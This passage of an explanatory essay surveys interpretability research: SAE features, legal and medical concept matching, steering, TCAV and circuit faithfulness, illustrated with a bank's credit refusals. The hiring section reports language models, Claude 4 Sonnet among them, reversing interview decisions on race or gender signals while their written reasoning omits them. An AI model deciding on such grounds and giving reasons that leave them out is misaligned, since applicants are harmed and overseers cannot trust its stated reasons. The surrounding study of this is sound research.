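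Chen found no sign that the language models had relied on this shortcut. But a score of 83.8 percent looks like good evidence for the names unless readers know how well a rule can score without them. Chen therefore recommends reporting every score next to the best score possible without the name. Names do carry information when the shortcut is removed. On passages cut at random positions, one scoring model reached a correlation of 0.33 using the correct names and 0.01 using shuffled names.

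Scores are also unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the source of the test passages, the random sample, the model that wrote the names and the wording of the names. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did. Under simulation, detection and purity scoring, the ten best features in one random sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. If the bank showed its regulator only the best-scoring features, a new sample could therefore produce a different list.

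### The 26 trade-secret factors

Trade-secret law is a good test of the first route because it has a list of concepts with written definitions. In trade-secret disputes, one company accuses another of taking its confidential information. CATO, a catalogue that legal experts compiled from cases in the 1990s, lists 26 factors, which are typical fact patterns that favour one side. For example, factor F4, that the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement, favours the plaintiff, while F19, that the plaintiff took no security measures, favours the defendant.

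In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) searched for all 26 factors in the open language models Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. Real judgments usually involve several factors at once, so they had Tencent's model Hy3 write passages of two to four sentences that each expressed one factor. DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled every passage against all 26 definitions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 settled disagreements between the two models. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor, at least 217 for each factor, and 901 passages with none.

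A human audit of the labels compared 220 passages with the definitions, without access to the models' decisions. It agreed with the models on 217 passages, or 98.6 percent. This is good evidence for the labels as a whole but weaker evidence for any single factor, because the audit included only eight passages for each. If a tenth of the labels for one factor were wrong, a sample of eight would contain no errors 43 percent of the time. Zhang and Ashley leave measuring agreement among several legal experts to future work.

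The researchers used about half of the passages to choose features and the other half to test them. They averaged the strength of every SAE feature over each passage's tokens, ranked the features by how well they separated passages with a factor from passages without it, and trained a simple classifier on the best one or five. The table shows the AUC on the test passages, averaged over all 26 factors, at the middle of the three layers they examined in each model.

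| What the classifier could use | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random features | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| The best single feature | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| The best five features | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

With the best of the three layers for each factor, the AUC of a single feature ranged from 0.86 for F14 (use of restricted materials) in Qwen3-1.7B to 1.00 for F26 (deception) in Qwen3-8B. These figures are slightly too high because Zhang and Ashley picked the best layer using the test passages, though the AUC at the second-best layer was typically only 0.011 lower. A probe that could use the whole activation separated the passages almost perfectly.

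The results show that a single feature is often enough to predict a factor, which is a slightly weaker finding than that the feature corresponds to the factor. A feature ranked well if it separated the passages in either direction, so one that was inactive when the factor was present would also have qualified.

A more serious limit, which Zhang and Ashley acknowledge, is that the study cannot separate the legal concept from its usual wording. They trained another classifier on counts of words and word pairs instead of a language model's activations, and it too was almost perfect. The passages that express a factor evidently share enough vocabulary to identify it. For instance, three of the four sample passages for F19 in the paper contain the words "shared drive with no access controls". A feature that responded to this phrase would score well without representing anything about the plaintiff's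 duty to protect a secret.

To separate a feature's response to legal facts from its response to wording, researchers would need passages that change the facts but keep the words. Zhang and Ashley suggest describing security measures taken by someone other than the plaintiff, or access restrictions that have no legal significance. They also want to test the same features on full judicial opinions, where facts are in dispute and evidence for a factor may be scattered over many pages. Most factors would be absent from most opinions, so even a feature with a high AUC could produce many false alarms.

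### Features in medical-image models

In medicine, researchers have used both routes on image models. The main weakness of this work is that clinicians have rarely judged whether the features match their concepts.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, started from the features. They used 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans to train SAEs on two image models, the biomedical model BiomedParse and the general-purpose model DINOv3. For each model, they selected the 100 features whose most strongly activating images most consistently showed the same organs. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, was given five images per feature and described what they had in common. A separate run of MedGemma was then given the same five images and had to pick the right description out of five. It chose correctly for 70 of the BiomedParse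 features and 83 of the DINOv3 features, compared with 20 expected by chance.

These numbers show that the descriptions fit the images, but they don't establish correspondence, because the judge never saw new images and never had to predict when a feature would not activate. The wrong descriptions came from other features chosen at random, so the judge may often have had to tell a head from an abdomen rather than tell two similar organs apart. No clinician took part in the judging, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step. The scans also showed only normal anatomy. The features captured body parts, scan types and the angle of the image, and it is unclear whether the method would find tumours or fractures.

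The same study supports the earlier point that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without its features being meaningful. The researchers also trained SAEs on an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights. These SAEs recovered up to 91.5 percent of the variation in its activations, but classifiers that used their features to identify anatomy reached an AUC of at most 0.65. The best AUCs with SAEs on the trained models were about 0.82 for BiomedParse and 0.85 for DINOv3.

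Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, started with about 20,000 mammograms labeled for masses and suspicious calcifications (small calcium deposits that can indicate cancer). For each finding, Nakka ranked 16,384 features by their average strength on images with that finding, then compared heatmaps of the top ten with the regions marked in the images. Seven of the ten calcification features activated strongly inside the marked region, but the mass features matched poorly.

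A numerical test gave different results. Nakka drew boxes around the strongest activations and scored their overlap with the marked regions from 0 to 1. The first four mass features scored about 0.3. The first calcification feature scored 0.26, but the next three scored below 0.01. These scores came from a version of the model given extra training on the findings. Without that training, no feature scored above 0.09. Ranking by average strength also has a flaw, because it favors features that are active on images with the finding even if they are also active on other images. One of the top calcification features responded to the background and was strongly active whether or not the finding was present.

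*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) runs a more careful test of an image model's scores for 200 concepts from kidney pathology. For each concept, the researchers collected 200 images that showed it and 200 that didn't, and checked whether the scores for unrelated concepts rose too. Some did, and the researchers attribute this to systematic errors in the model or the data. In *RadPRISM* (2026), six radiology residents, supervised by two senior radiologists, reviewed descriptions that a model had retrieved for 19 concepts and confirmed that most of the descriptions matched the images. But the model had learned its concepts from structured radiology reports, so the radiologists did not have to work out what an unlabelled feature meant.

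### How features and concepts come apart

A single feature can match two concepts. In Qwen3-1.7B, Zhang and Ashley's search matched the same feature to F16, that the information could be reverse-engineered, and F25, that the defendant did reverse-engineer it. Reverse-engineering a product means working out how it was made by examining it. The difference between the concepts matters in court. If a defendant stole the drawings of a machine that any engineer could have taken apart and copied, F16 applies but F25 does not. Translating the feature as "the defendant reverse-engineered the machine" would then wrongly imply that the defendant obtained the design honestly.

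The feature still had an AUC of 0.95 for F25. Passages about F16 made up about one in thirty of the examples without F25, so a feature that responded equally to both factors would have lost only about 0.02 in AUC. The other two models had separate features for F16 and F25, but all three models had at least one pair of factors that shared a feature.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) helps explain such cases in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* by distinguishing concepts from propositions, which combine concepts into something that can be true or false. A model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Chalmers considers SAEs better suited to finding concepts than propositions, but many expert concepts are really propositions. For example, F16 and F25 both involve reverse engineering but differ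 in whether anybody did it. Similarly, "she missed a payment" and "she has never missed a payment" might activate the same feature in a model that reads loan applications as text.

The opposite problem is splitting, in which several features share one concept. In MAIRA-2, Bouzid and colleagues found two features for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and two for a raised diaphragm, even though they used a Matryoshka SAE, a type designed partly to reduce splitting. It trains small dictionaries inside larger ones, so the first features have to rebuild the activation alone and tend to capture broad concepts. F14 may be another example, since a single feature predicted it with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.91, and five features together reached about 0.97. In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) found something similar in cancer pathology. When they changed one feature to alter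 the tissue in an image, unrelated things often changed too, and shifting a whole pattern of features worked better.

If a network splits one concept across several features, a bank could give the wrong reasons for a refusal. Suppose missed payments accounted for 30 percent of an applicant's refusal score, but the network had separate features for missed card, phone, rent, car and mortgage payments, each accounting for 6 percent. If the bank ranked the features individually, all five might come below income at 10 percent, and the refusal letter would omit the main reason. The bank has to group the features by concept before ranking them.

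Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a general feature fails to activate on some instances of its concept because a more specific feature activates instead. SAE training encourages this because it penalises the sum of feature strengths, multiplied by a coefficient λ. Suppose an applicant missed a mortgage payment, and her activation is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "missed payment" and one for "mortgage". An SAE with a feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. An SAE with one feature pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same activation with a single strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the combined feature, and the general "missed payment" feature does not activate.

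If 200 of 1,000 applicants with missed payments had missed a mortgage payment, the general feature would have a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 80 percent, because it would not activate for those 200. Every application that did activate it would include a missed payment, so researchers could find the omitted cases only by starting from experts' labels and checking which missed payments the feature didn't catch.

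Some concepts have no feature. Chalmers mentions an SAE study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in which just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own features, even though the largest dictionary had 34 million. A larger dictionary might have included the rest. So a bank that finds no feature for postcode cannot conclude that its network ignores postcodes. A probe might still detect them.

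Other features have no name. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on representations of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, and studied 397 features that predicted later disease. Gemini 2.5 Pro named each feature, then used the name to predict which of 40 patients activated it. The researchers accepted a name if at least 75 percent of these predictions were correct. By this standard, 88.6 percent of the features from written reports had a usable name, but only 52.5 percent of those from CT images did.

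That gap arises partly because the naming model had to interpret the image features from the accompanying reports. One feature without a usable name predicted later infection and sepsis. Radiologists who looked at the scans that activated it saw badly swollen loops of bowel filled with fluid. *MedConcept* (2026), which also checks image features against radiology reports, cautions that a feature that matches nothing in the text is not necessarily wrong, because radiologists often leave out normal or secondary findings. Both studies suggest that experts should look at an unnamed feature before anyone decides that it has no meaning in their field.

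### Whether experts have the words

Some features may remain unnamed because no profession has a word for what they represent. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that humans and machines divide up the world differently. They expect that even concepts that seem shared would differ on close inspection. Their example is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI found in 2017, whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume it matches the human concept. Hewitt and colleagues would call it sentiment_M, for "machine", as a reminder that it only overlaps with the human concept and that researchers don't yet know where the two differ.

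They propose creating new words for machine concepts and teaching them to people. A precedent comes from chess, where Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that were new to human players and successfully taught them to four top grandmasters. New words can also convey human concepts to models. Hewitt and colleagues trained a language model to understand an invented word for a desired length of answer, without changing the rest of the model.

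The main reply is that existing words are enough, because people can combine them into longer descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may always be possible but think it would be too cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time you mention one. Their argument is strong for researchers, who may refer to a concept every day, but weaker for the refused applicant, who needs the concept once and would have to learn a new word before she could dispute it. The swollen bowel loops also support the reply, since the radiologists had no single term for the feature and described it well with ordinary words. But a description can become too long to be useful, and the CJEU requires explanations to be concise.

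A familiar word can mislead too. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a new word that made Google's Gemma model answer in a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, it suggested words including "lack", which seemed to them to have little to do with short answers. They use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that affect the model as the new word does but puzzle people. If a bank's model explained its decisions in its own words, a term such as "stability" might likewise have a meaning no credit officer would guess.

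Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, consider the stronger possibility that models use distinctions people could not adequately express. They offer a mathematical argument that such distinctions could exist. There are only as many finite descriptions as whole numbers, but an idealised network with continuous activations has a larger infinity of possible properties, so most of them have no description. This argument has little bearing on actual networks, because computers store each activation with limited precision. A real network therefore has a finite number of states, and a long enough list could describe any set of them, though no human could read most of those lists. Pierucci and colleagues agree that experiments are needed to determine whether trained models use indescribable distinctions.

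*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states the optimistic view as a conjecture that neural networks have few or no concepts that are both vital to their behaviour and impossible for humans to understand. The unnamed features in MAIRA-2 and the CT model do not show whether this is true, because the features themselves or the naming process may be poor.

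A translator can report a feature without naming it. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers can locate a representation and measure its effects without being able to say what it means. The bank could tell its regulator that an unnamed feature contributed a certain share of the refusal score, which would be more honest than choosing the nearest familiar term. But the applicant would have nothing to dispute. If the share were large enough to make the feature a principal reason for the refusal, Regulation B would still require the bank to say what that reason was.

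## Testing whether a model uses a concept

A feature can match an expert concept perfectly and still have no effect on the model's decisions. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, reduces many questions about neural networks to what information a network contains and what information it uses. A refused applicant needs to know the specific reason for her refusal, and a concept can affect her score without being that reason.

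Suppose the bank made its credit network by retraining an older network that used postcodes to detect fraud. The ninth layer still computes one number for postcode and one for debt, and an applicant's activation is (2, 5). The next layer multiplies the first number by 0 and the second by 1 and adds the results, so it passes on 5 whatever her postcode is. If the network has no other route for this information, her postcode cannot affect her score. A probe could still read her postcode perfectly from the first number, so an auditor who relied on the probe would wrongly accuse the bank of using postcodes.

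Suppose the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0, and this applicant scores 3. The engineers remove three concepts, one at a time, from the model's activations for her application.

| Concept | Can a probe read it? | Her score without it | What the tests support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | Yes | 3 | The network represents it but ignores it |
| Length of residence | Yes | 2.9 | It influences the score, but too little to be a main reason |
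| Excessive debts | Yes | −1 | It influences the score enough to reverse the refusal |

The reversal suggests that debts are the reason for the refusal, but doesn't prove it. The direction that the engineers call "excessive debts" might respond to the number of credit cards instead, in which case the cards are the reason. A concept can be a reason even if removing it doesn't reverse the decision. If another applicant had both heavy debts and missed payments, and either was enough for a refusal, the model would still refuse her after the engineers removed one of the two concepts.

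### Ablation, steering and swapping

Engineers can change a concept's strength in several ways. Let a be an activation and u a direction of length 1 that they have matched to a concept. The concept's strength is then a·u, and ablation to zero replaces the activation with

a′ = a − (a·u)u

This can be a drastic change. If the strength is between 10 and 12 for every real applicant, later layers have never had to handle a zero, and the output may change simply because the network malfunctions. A gentler version sets the strength to a chosen value b:

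a′ = a − (a·u − b)u

With b = 11, later layers receive a normal value but can no longer use this direction to tell applicants apart.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, a′ = a + αu, where α sets the strength. A swap suppresses one concept and activates another in its place. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested a swap on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The model completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed its features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento" instead.

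A successful swap is usually better evidence than a successful ablation. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but very few would make it answer "Sacramento".

### Sensitivity to a concept direction

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures how an output would respond to a very small push towards a concept. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, an Oxford thesis, explains the method and examines its weaknesses. Researchers collect examples that show the concept and a comparison set, usually of random examples. They run the network on both and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations at one layer. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, v. For each input in a class, such as refused applications, the researchers calculate the slope of the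 class's output h along v:

S = ∇h(a)·v

The TCAV score is the share of those inputs for which S is positive. If a small push towards "missed payments" would raise the refusal score of 90 out of 100 refused applicants, the TCAV score is 0.9. A classifier will find some direction even between two sets of random examples, so researchers also calculate scores for these random directions and check that the concept's score differs significantly from them.

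TCAV counts only the sign of each slope, not its size, so a concept with a negligible effect can have a score of 1. It also counts applicants who have never missed a payment, if moving their activations towards the "missed payments" concept would hurt them. A high score is therefore evidence that a concept can influence a class of decisions, but it does not explain any individual decision.

Nicolson found further problems with the vectors themselves. Vectors for the same concept can give contradictory results at different layers. In a network trained on photographs, stripes appeared to make the labels "tiger" and "leopard" more likely when tested at a late layer, but to make no difference at earlier layers. Vectors can also depend on position, so examples with stripes on the left produce a vector for "stripes on the left".

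A vector can also represent two concepts at once. Nicolson trained a network to recognise striped triangles in artificial images where triangles were the only red shapes. Red had a high TCAV score, although the correct label depended only on stripes and shape. The network had recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so Nicolson considers it unlikely that it used colour. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" pointed partly the same way, and a push towards one was also a push towards the other. (Perfect accuracy doesn't quite rule out the use of colour, because a network could treat red as extra evidence of a triangle without making any mistakes.)

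All this matters for a medical example in Nicolson's thesis. Nicolson trained a network to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from benign growths, and it reached an AUC of 0.91. He then tested concepts that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks and atypical pigmentation, and possible distractions, such as a ruler in the photograph. The results initially looked reassuring because the irregular and atypical concepts had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores were consistent across layers.

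But the classifiers behind the medical vectors were poor. With random images as the comparison set, their accuracy was only 50 to 65 percent, where guessing gives 50. Nicolson then used images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, which raised accuracy to between 60 and 75 percent. However, the vector for regular blood vessels was now most similar to the vector for irregular blood vessels, the opposite concept. Nicolson suspects this happened because both had the same comparison images, which showed neither kind of vessel. Each vector may therefore partly have represented the presence of visible vessels.

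Nicolson concluded that neither set of medical scores could be interpreted. A hospital that saw only the scores might have told its doctors that the network judged moles much as they do. The result for the ruler was also unclear, since the ruler seemed to make a melanoma label more likely at one layer and less likely at another. Nicolson recommends calculating vectors at several layers, checking whether related concepts have plausible similarities, and mapping which parts of the image each vector depends on.

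### A diagnosis inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a question for a patient. Their prompt described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model had to complete a sentence naming the one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure.

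The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features related to it were active. Some respond most strongly to the word itself, some to descriptions of the symptoms, and others to any discussion of the condition. The researchers grouped these features by hand and drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output on this prompt. In the graph, the features for pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia group, followed by those for blood pressure. The preeclampsia group in turn promoted features for visual problems and protein in the urine. Another active group represented disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which can cause similar pain.

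An attribution graph describes a more readable imitation of the model, so the researchers tested its main claim on Claude itself by suppressing the preeclampsia features. The features for the associated symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile-duct disorders. The new answer is better evidence than the change in the symptom features, because the intervention method can force some features to change as the graph predicts. Mere damage to the model would be unlikely to produce an answer that fits the other candidate diagnosis so well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that preeclampsia was a reason for the original answer.

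If a doctor already suspected preeclampsia because the patient was pregnant and had high blood pressure, the model's agreement would add little evidence, since the model relied mostly on the same two facts.

Lindsey and colleagues stress that this was one brief case with textbook symptoms and that the graph is only a partial account. Another of their cases was harder to interpret. A 45-year-old man had fatigue, mild breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. This was a sensible question, because chest pain helps to distinguish heart failure from a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. Features for both conditions promoted this question, but the features for blocked blood supply received only weak input from the man's symptoms. The researchers knew which concepts had influenced the question but could not tell whether the model was comparing the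 two diagnoses.

### Steering financial judgements

Tatsat and Shater (2025) applied several of these methods to finance in *Beyond the Black Box*. In their main steering experiment, Google's language model Gemma-2B rated statements about companies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. It then rated them again while the researchers strengthened feature 471, which they had linked to credit risk. With the feature strengthened, the model correctly rated 953 "very positive" statements, up from 654, and wrongly rated 36 neutral statements "somewhat positive", down from 132.

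The feature clearly influences the ratings, but it is much less clear that the improvement was related to credit risk. Most of the newly correct "very positive" statements had previously been rated "somewhat positive", so a feature that made the model more likely to answer "very positive" could have produced much of this gain. The researchers compared the steered model only with the unsteered one. Steering an unrelated feature with the same strength would have been a useful control.

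Their patching experiment on GPT-2 has a similar weakness. It found components in layers 8 and 10 that favoured correct completions, such as a share price rising when revenue grows. But in their example of an altered sentence, revenue still grows and only the price movement changes, so the comparison cannot isolate what the model does with information about revenue.

In another experiment, Tatsat and Shater tested only whether a concept was readable. They wrote hypothetical loan notes and measured what share of the feature activity came from features related to bias. That share was 41 percent for a note that called a single mother a high risk, compared with 25 and 28 percent for two neutral notes. A bank could use such a measure to flag notes for review. But the model made no lending decisions, so the results cannot show whether biased language would have affected a decision.

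Tatsat and Shater (2026) have since published the work as a technical paper on Risk.net, a financial news site. An October podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), presents it as a method for monitoring AI. Readable features may be enough for monitoring if they reliably accompany the behaviour a bank wants to catch, but they are not enough for a refusal letter.

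Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) used stronger controls in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*. They matched 7,278 of the 131,072 features in an SAE for the larger model Gemma-2-9B to 46 economic topics, including leverage, monetary policy and risk aversion. They then had the model choose between a safe investment and a risky one. The probability of choosing the risky investment changed gradually as they strengthened a risk-aversion feature, but jumped when they prompted the model to be 1, 2 or 3 percent more risk-averse. The prompts also changed the activity of many unrelated concepts, some by about as much as risk aversion itself.

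A second experiment offered the model two equally risky projects, one worth more than the other. Risk aversion should not affect this choice. The steered model chose the more valuable project at every strength the researchers tried, whereas increasingly strong instructions eventually made the model choose the less valuable one. Steering therefore changed only the choice that risk aversion should affect, which supports the feature's name.

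Steering also corrected one of the model's forecasts for the 2008 financial crisis. The model had predicted that the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills would rise, while professional forecasters predicted a fall. Chen and colleagues strengthened a feature for quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to lower interest rates, and the forecast reversed. They describe this as correcting an omission, because the model's original justification left out the central bank's rate cuts. But a push towards lower interest rates might have corrected the forecast whatever had caused the error.

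These steering results don't show how much a feature contributes when nobody strengthens it. Chen and colleagues estimated that contribution from the slope of the output with respect to each feature, and their estimates differed sharply from the model's own explanations.

### Race and gender in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender, such as the applicant's name. The models had to decide whether to offer an interview, and every prompt told them not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in simple tests. But when the researchers added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or asked for only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, favouring Black over White applicants and women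 over men.

In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, changing the signal of race or gender reversed the decision on 63 résumés. The model's written reasoning for these decisions never mentioned race or gender. Whether those applicants got an interview depended on the signal, so any explanation that omits it is missing a reason. Other applicants would have had the same result either way, and the average difference in interview rates doesn't show which applicants were affected.

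Comparing pairs of résumés was enough to establish this influence. Evidence from inside the models became useful when the signal was ambiguous. The researchers made the résumés anonymous and added membership of a college alumni group. Some versions named a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) and others a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, but they could have been responding to differences in prestige or academic focus.

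To test whether race was involved, Karvonen and Marks computed a direction for race from a separate, artificial dataset by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. They then set the models' activations along this direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This greatly reduced the preference between colleges, which would be unlikely if the models had responded only to prestige. Karvonen and Marks call this their strongest evidence that the models inferred race, but accept that it isn't conclusive. They could edit activations only in open models, so the result does not explain Claude's 63 reversed decisions.

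### When interventions mislead

An intervention can push a network into states that it would never reach on its own. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to negative values, although such features are never negative in normal use. When they studied how Claude declines to answer questions about unfamiliar people, they had to make features much stronger than they were on the original prompts. They took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Karvonen and Marks saw a more obvious failure when they set the race and gender directions to zero. The Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers, although two other model families they tested still could.

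Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping the edited values within a concept's normal range. Activation patching does this by using values from a real input, and the midpoint edit does it by using a value between two real averages. The Gemma-3 models still worked after the midpoint edit, but the worst-affected model scored 3.7 percentage points lower on a general knowledge test.

Varying the strength of an intervention provides another check. If the bank's network depends on missed payments, small changes in that feature should have some effect on the refusal score. If nothing happens until the feature reaches ten times its highest normal strength, the effect more likely comes from a malfunction. Gradual changes like those Chen and colleagues found are some evidence that a network uses a concept, but they aren't proof, because a network can also malfunction gradually.

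Engineers can also compare the effect with that of random directions. Suppose a push of length 2 towards "missed payments" raises the refusal score by 1.5, while pushes of the same length in 100 random directions change it by at most 0.2. The size of the push then cannot explain the effect. But this test is easy to pass, because most random directions don't match anything the network has learned to respond to. A harder test is to compare the effect with that of equal pushes along other real features, such as income or card balances, though a feature that passes may still have the wrong name.

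Ablation can also miss a real dependence. Suppose two components in the bank's network both calculate the debt-to-income ratio, and the second takes over if the first fails. Removing either one leaves the applicant's score at 3, so engineers who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters. Removing both lowers the score to −1. Engineers can test components in groups, but they first have to guess which ones belong together. Editing a concept at every layer, as Karvonen and Marks did, leaves fewer places for a backup. If the concept is a field on the application form, such as postcode, the engineers can change the entry, which alters every internal copy at once.

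A feature can affect a model's output even if its label is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Removing such a feature could change a model's answer about God without showing that the model had used that concept. Steering is similarly limited because it shows how a feature affects the output, not which inputs activate it. For example, when Chen and colleagues steered Gemma towards "derivatives", it produced words such as "option" and "straddle", but this doesn't show that the feature activates on text about derivatives.

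The bank can test the name "short credit history" by removing the feature and checking how refusal scores change for unusual applicants. If the score falls for the 22-year-old with a long credit record but not for the 50-year-old immigrant without one, the feature responds to youth. The network has then been raising the younger applicant's refusal score because of her age, and a letter that attributes her refusal to her credit history is false. Testing only typical young applicants could lead the engineers to confirm the wrong name, because most of them also have short credit histories and their scores would fall in either case.

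## Measuring whether a circuit is faithful to the model

The interventions described so far test one concept at a time, but a refusal usually depends on several. The bank's engineers therefore also need to know whether the whole circuit they have found produces the network's decisions. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the resulting refusal score with the full network's.

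A network gives some score even when engineers have ablated all of it, so they subtract that baseline first. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, define a circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the output that the engineers measure, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the empty circuit, which is the network with every component ablated. Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit gives the same output as the empty circuit and 1 if it gives the same output as the full network. Suppose an applicant scores 3 in the bank's full network, −1 in the empty circuit and 2 in the engineers' circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is then (2 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.75.

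The result depends on the kind of ablation. If the engineers used zeros instead of average values, the empty circuit might score 1. If their circuit still scored 2, its faithfulness would drop to (2 − 1) / (3 − 1), or 0.5.

### Scores above 1

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, got two very different scores from this ratio. They studied how Pythia-70m, a small language model, handles sentences that are still ambiguous. "The guitarist knew the song" can be followed by a full stop or by "was", as in "The guitarist knew the song was too long". "After the politician signed the bill" can be followed by a comma or by "was". They measured how strongly the model preferred one continuation to the other, and assembled a circuit of SAE features for each type of sentence. The guitarist circuit had 155 features and a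 faithfulness of 0.20, while the politician circuit had 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48.

The first score means that the circuit recovered a fifth of the model's preference. The second means that, measured from the baseline, the circuit's preference was about three and a half times as strong as the model's. A circuit can score above 1 when it leaves out features that weaken the preference. Suppose the bank's applicant has a steady job, which lowers her refusal score, and the engineers' circuit omits it. The circuit might then give her a refusal score of 5 instead of the model's 3, for a faithfulness of 1.5. A regulator who thought 1.5 was better than 1 would overestimate how strongly the network favoured refusal and would not learn that her job counted in her favour.

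Hanna and Mueller treat both scores as signs of missing features, and report that getting close to 1 would take many hundreds of them. Their circuits also had some help, because the researchers kept every feature in the model's earliest layers, which mostly detect particular words, whether or not the search had selected it. They therefore claim only to have found the most influential features. That is enough to show that the model uses grammatical information, but a translation of those 65 features could not tell a reader how strongly the model leaned towards one reading. (A score of exactly 1 doesn't rule out missing components either, since two omitted components can cancel each other out.)

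### Recovering performance and matching the model

Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want to find the components that help a model do a task, while others want to find every component that affects its performance, including those that worsen it. MIB has a separate measure for each goal. Both measures use a plot of faithfulness against circuit size, with circuits of ten sizes ranging from 0.1 percent of the network's connections to all of them.

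The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under that curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best. If one method's circuits scored 1.5 at every size and another's scored 1, the first method would have the better CPR (1.5 against 1) and the second would have the better CMD (0 against 0.5).

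CMD suits the regulator's question better than CPR, although CPR might seem to fit a refusal letter, which lists only what counted against the applicant. CMD penalises a circuit for being too strong as well as too weak, whereas CPR rewards it for being too strong. A circuit that is too strong can't show how large each reason for the refusal was.

Some methods do very well on CMD. The best method overall scored 0.00 on arithmetic in the language model Llama-3.1 8B and 0.22 on a set of difficult science questions, where random circuits scored about 0.74. Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to use a circuit chosen in advance, to check whether the methods found the right connections. The best method on this test separated the circuit's connections from the rest with an AUC of 0.81, which is well above chance, but it still made many mistakes.

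A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how strictly researchers isolate the circuit from the rest of the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. The strict version keeps only the connections in the circuit. The looser version, which the paper describes as more common, keeps all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. In the largest model they tested, one small circuit gave the right answer about 12 percent of the time under the strict version and about 97 percent under the looser one. Researchers should therefore report which connections they kept alongside a faithfulness score.

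### How much the circuit varies

If the bank's engineers repeated their search next month with new applications, they would probably find a different circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this variation by extracting 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The models had to copy a pattern, answering D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. For each model, the researchers used four sets of words at different levels of frequency and one mixed set, and ran three searches on each set with fresh samples. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections found in both by the number found in either.

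| Model | Overlap, same word frequency | Overlap, different word frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 |
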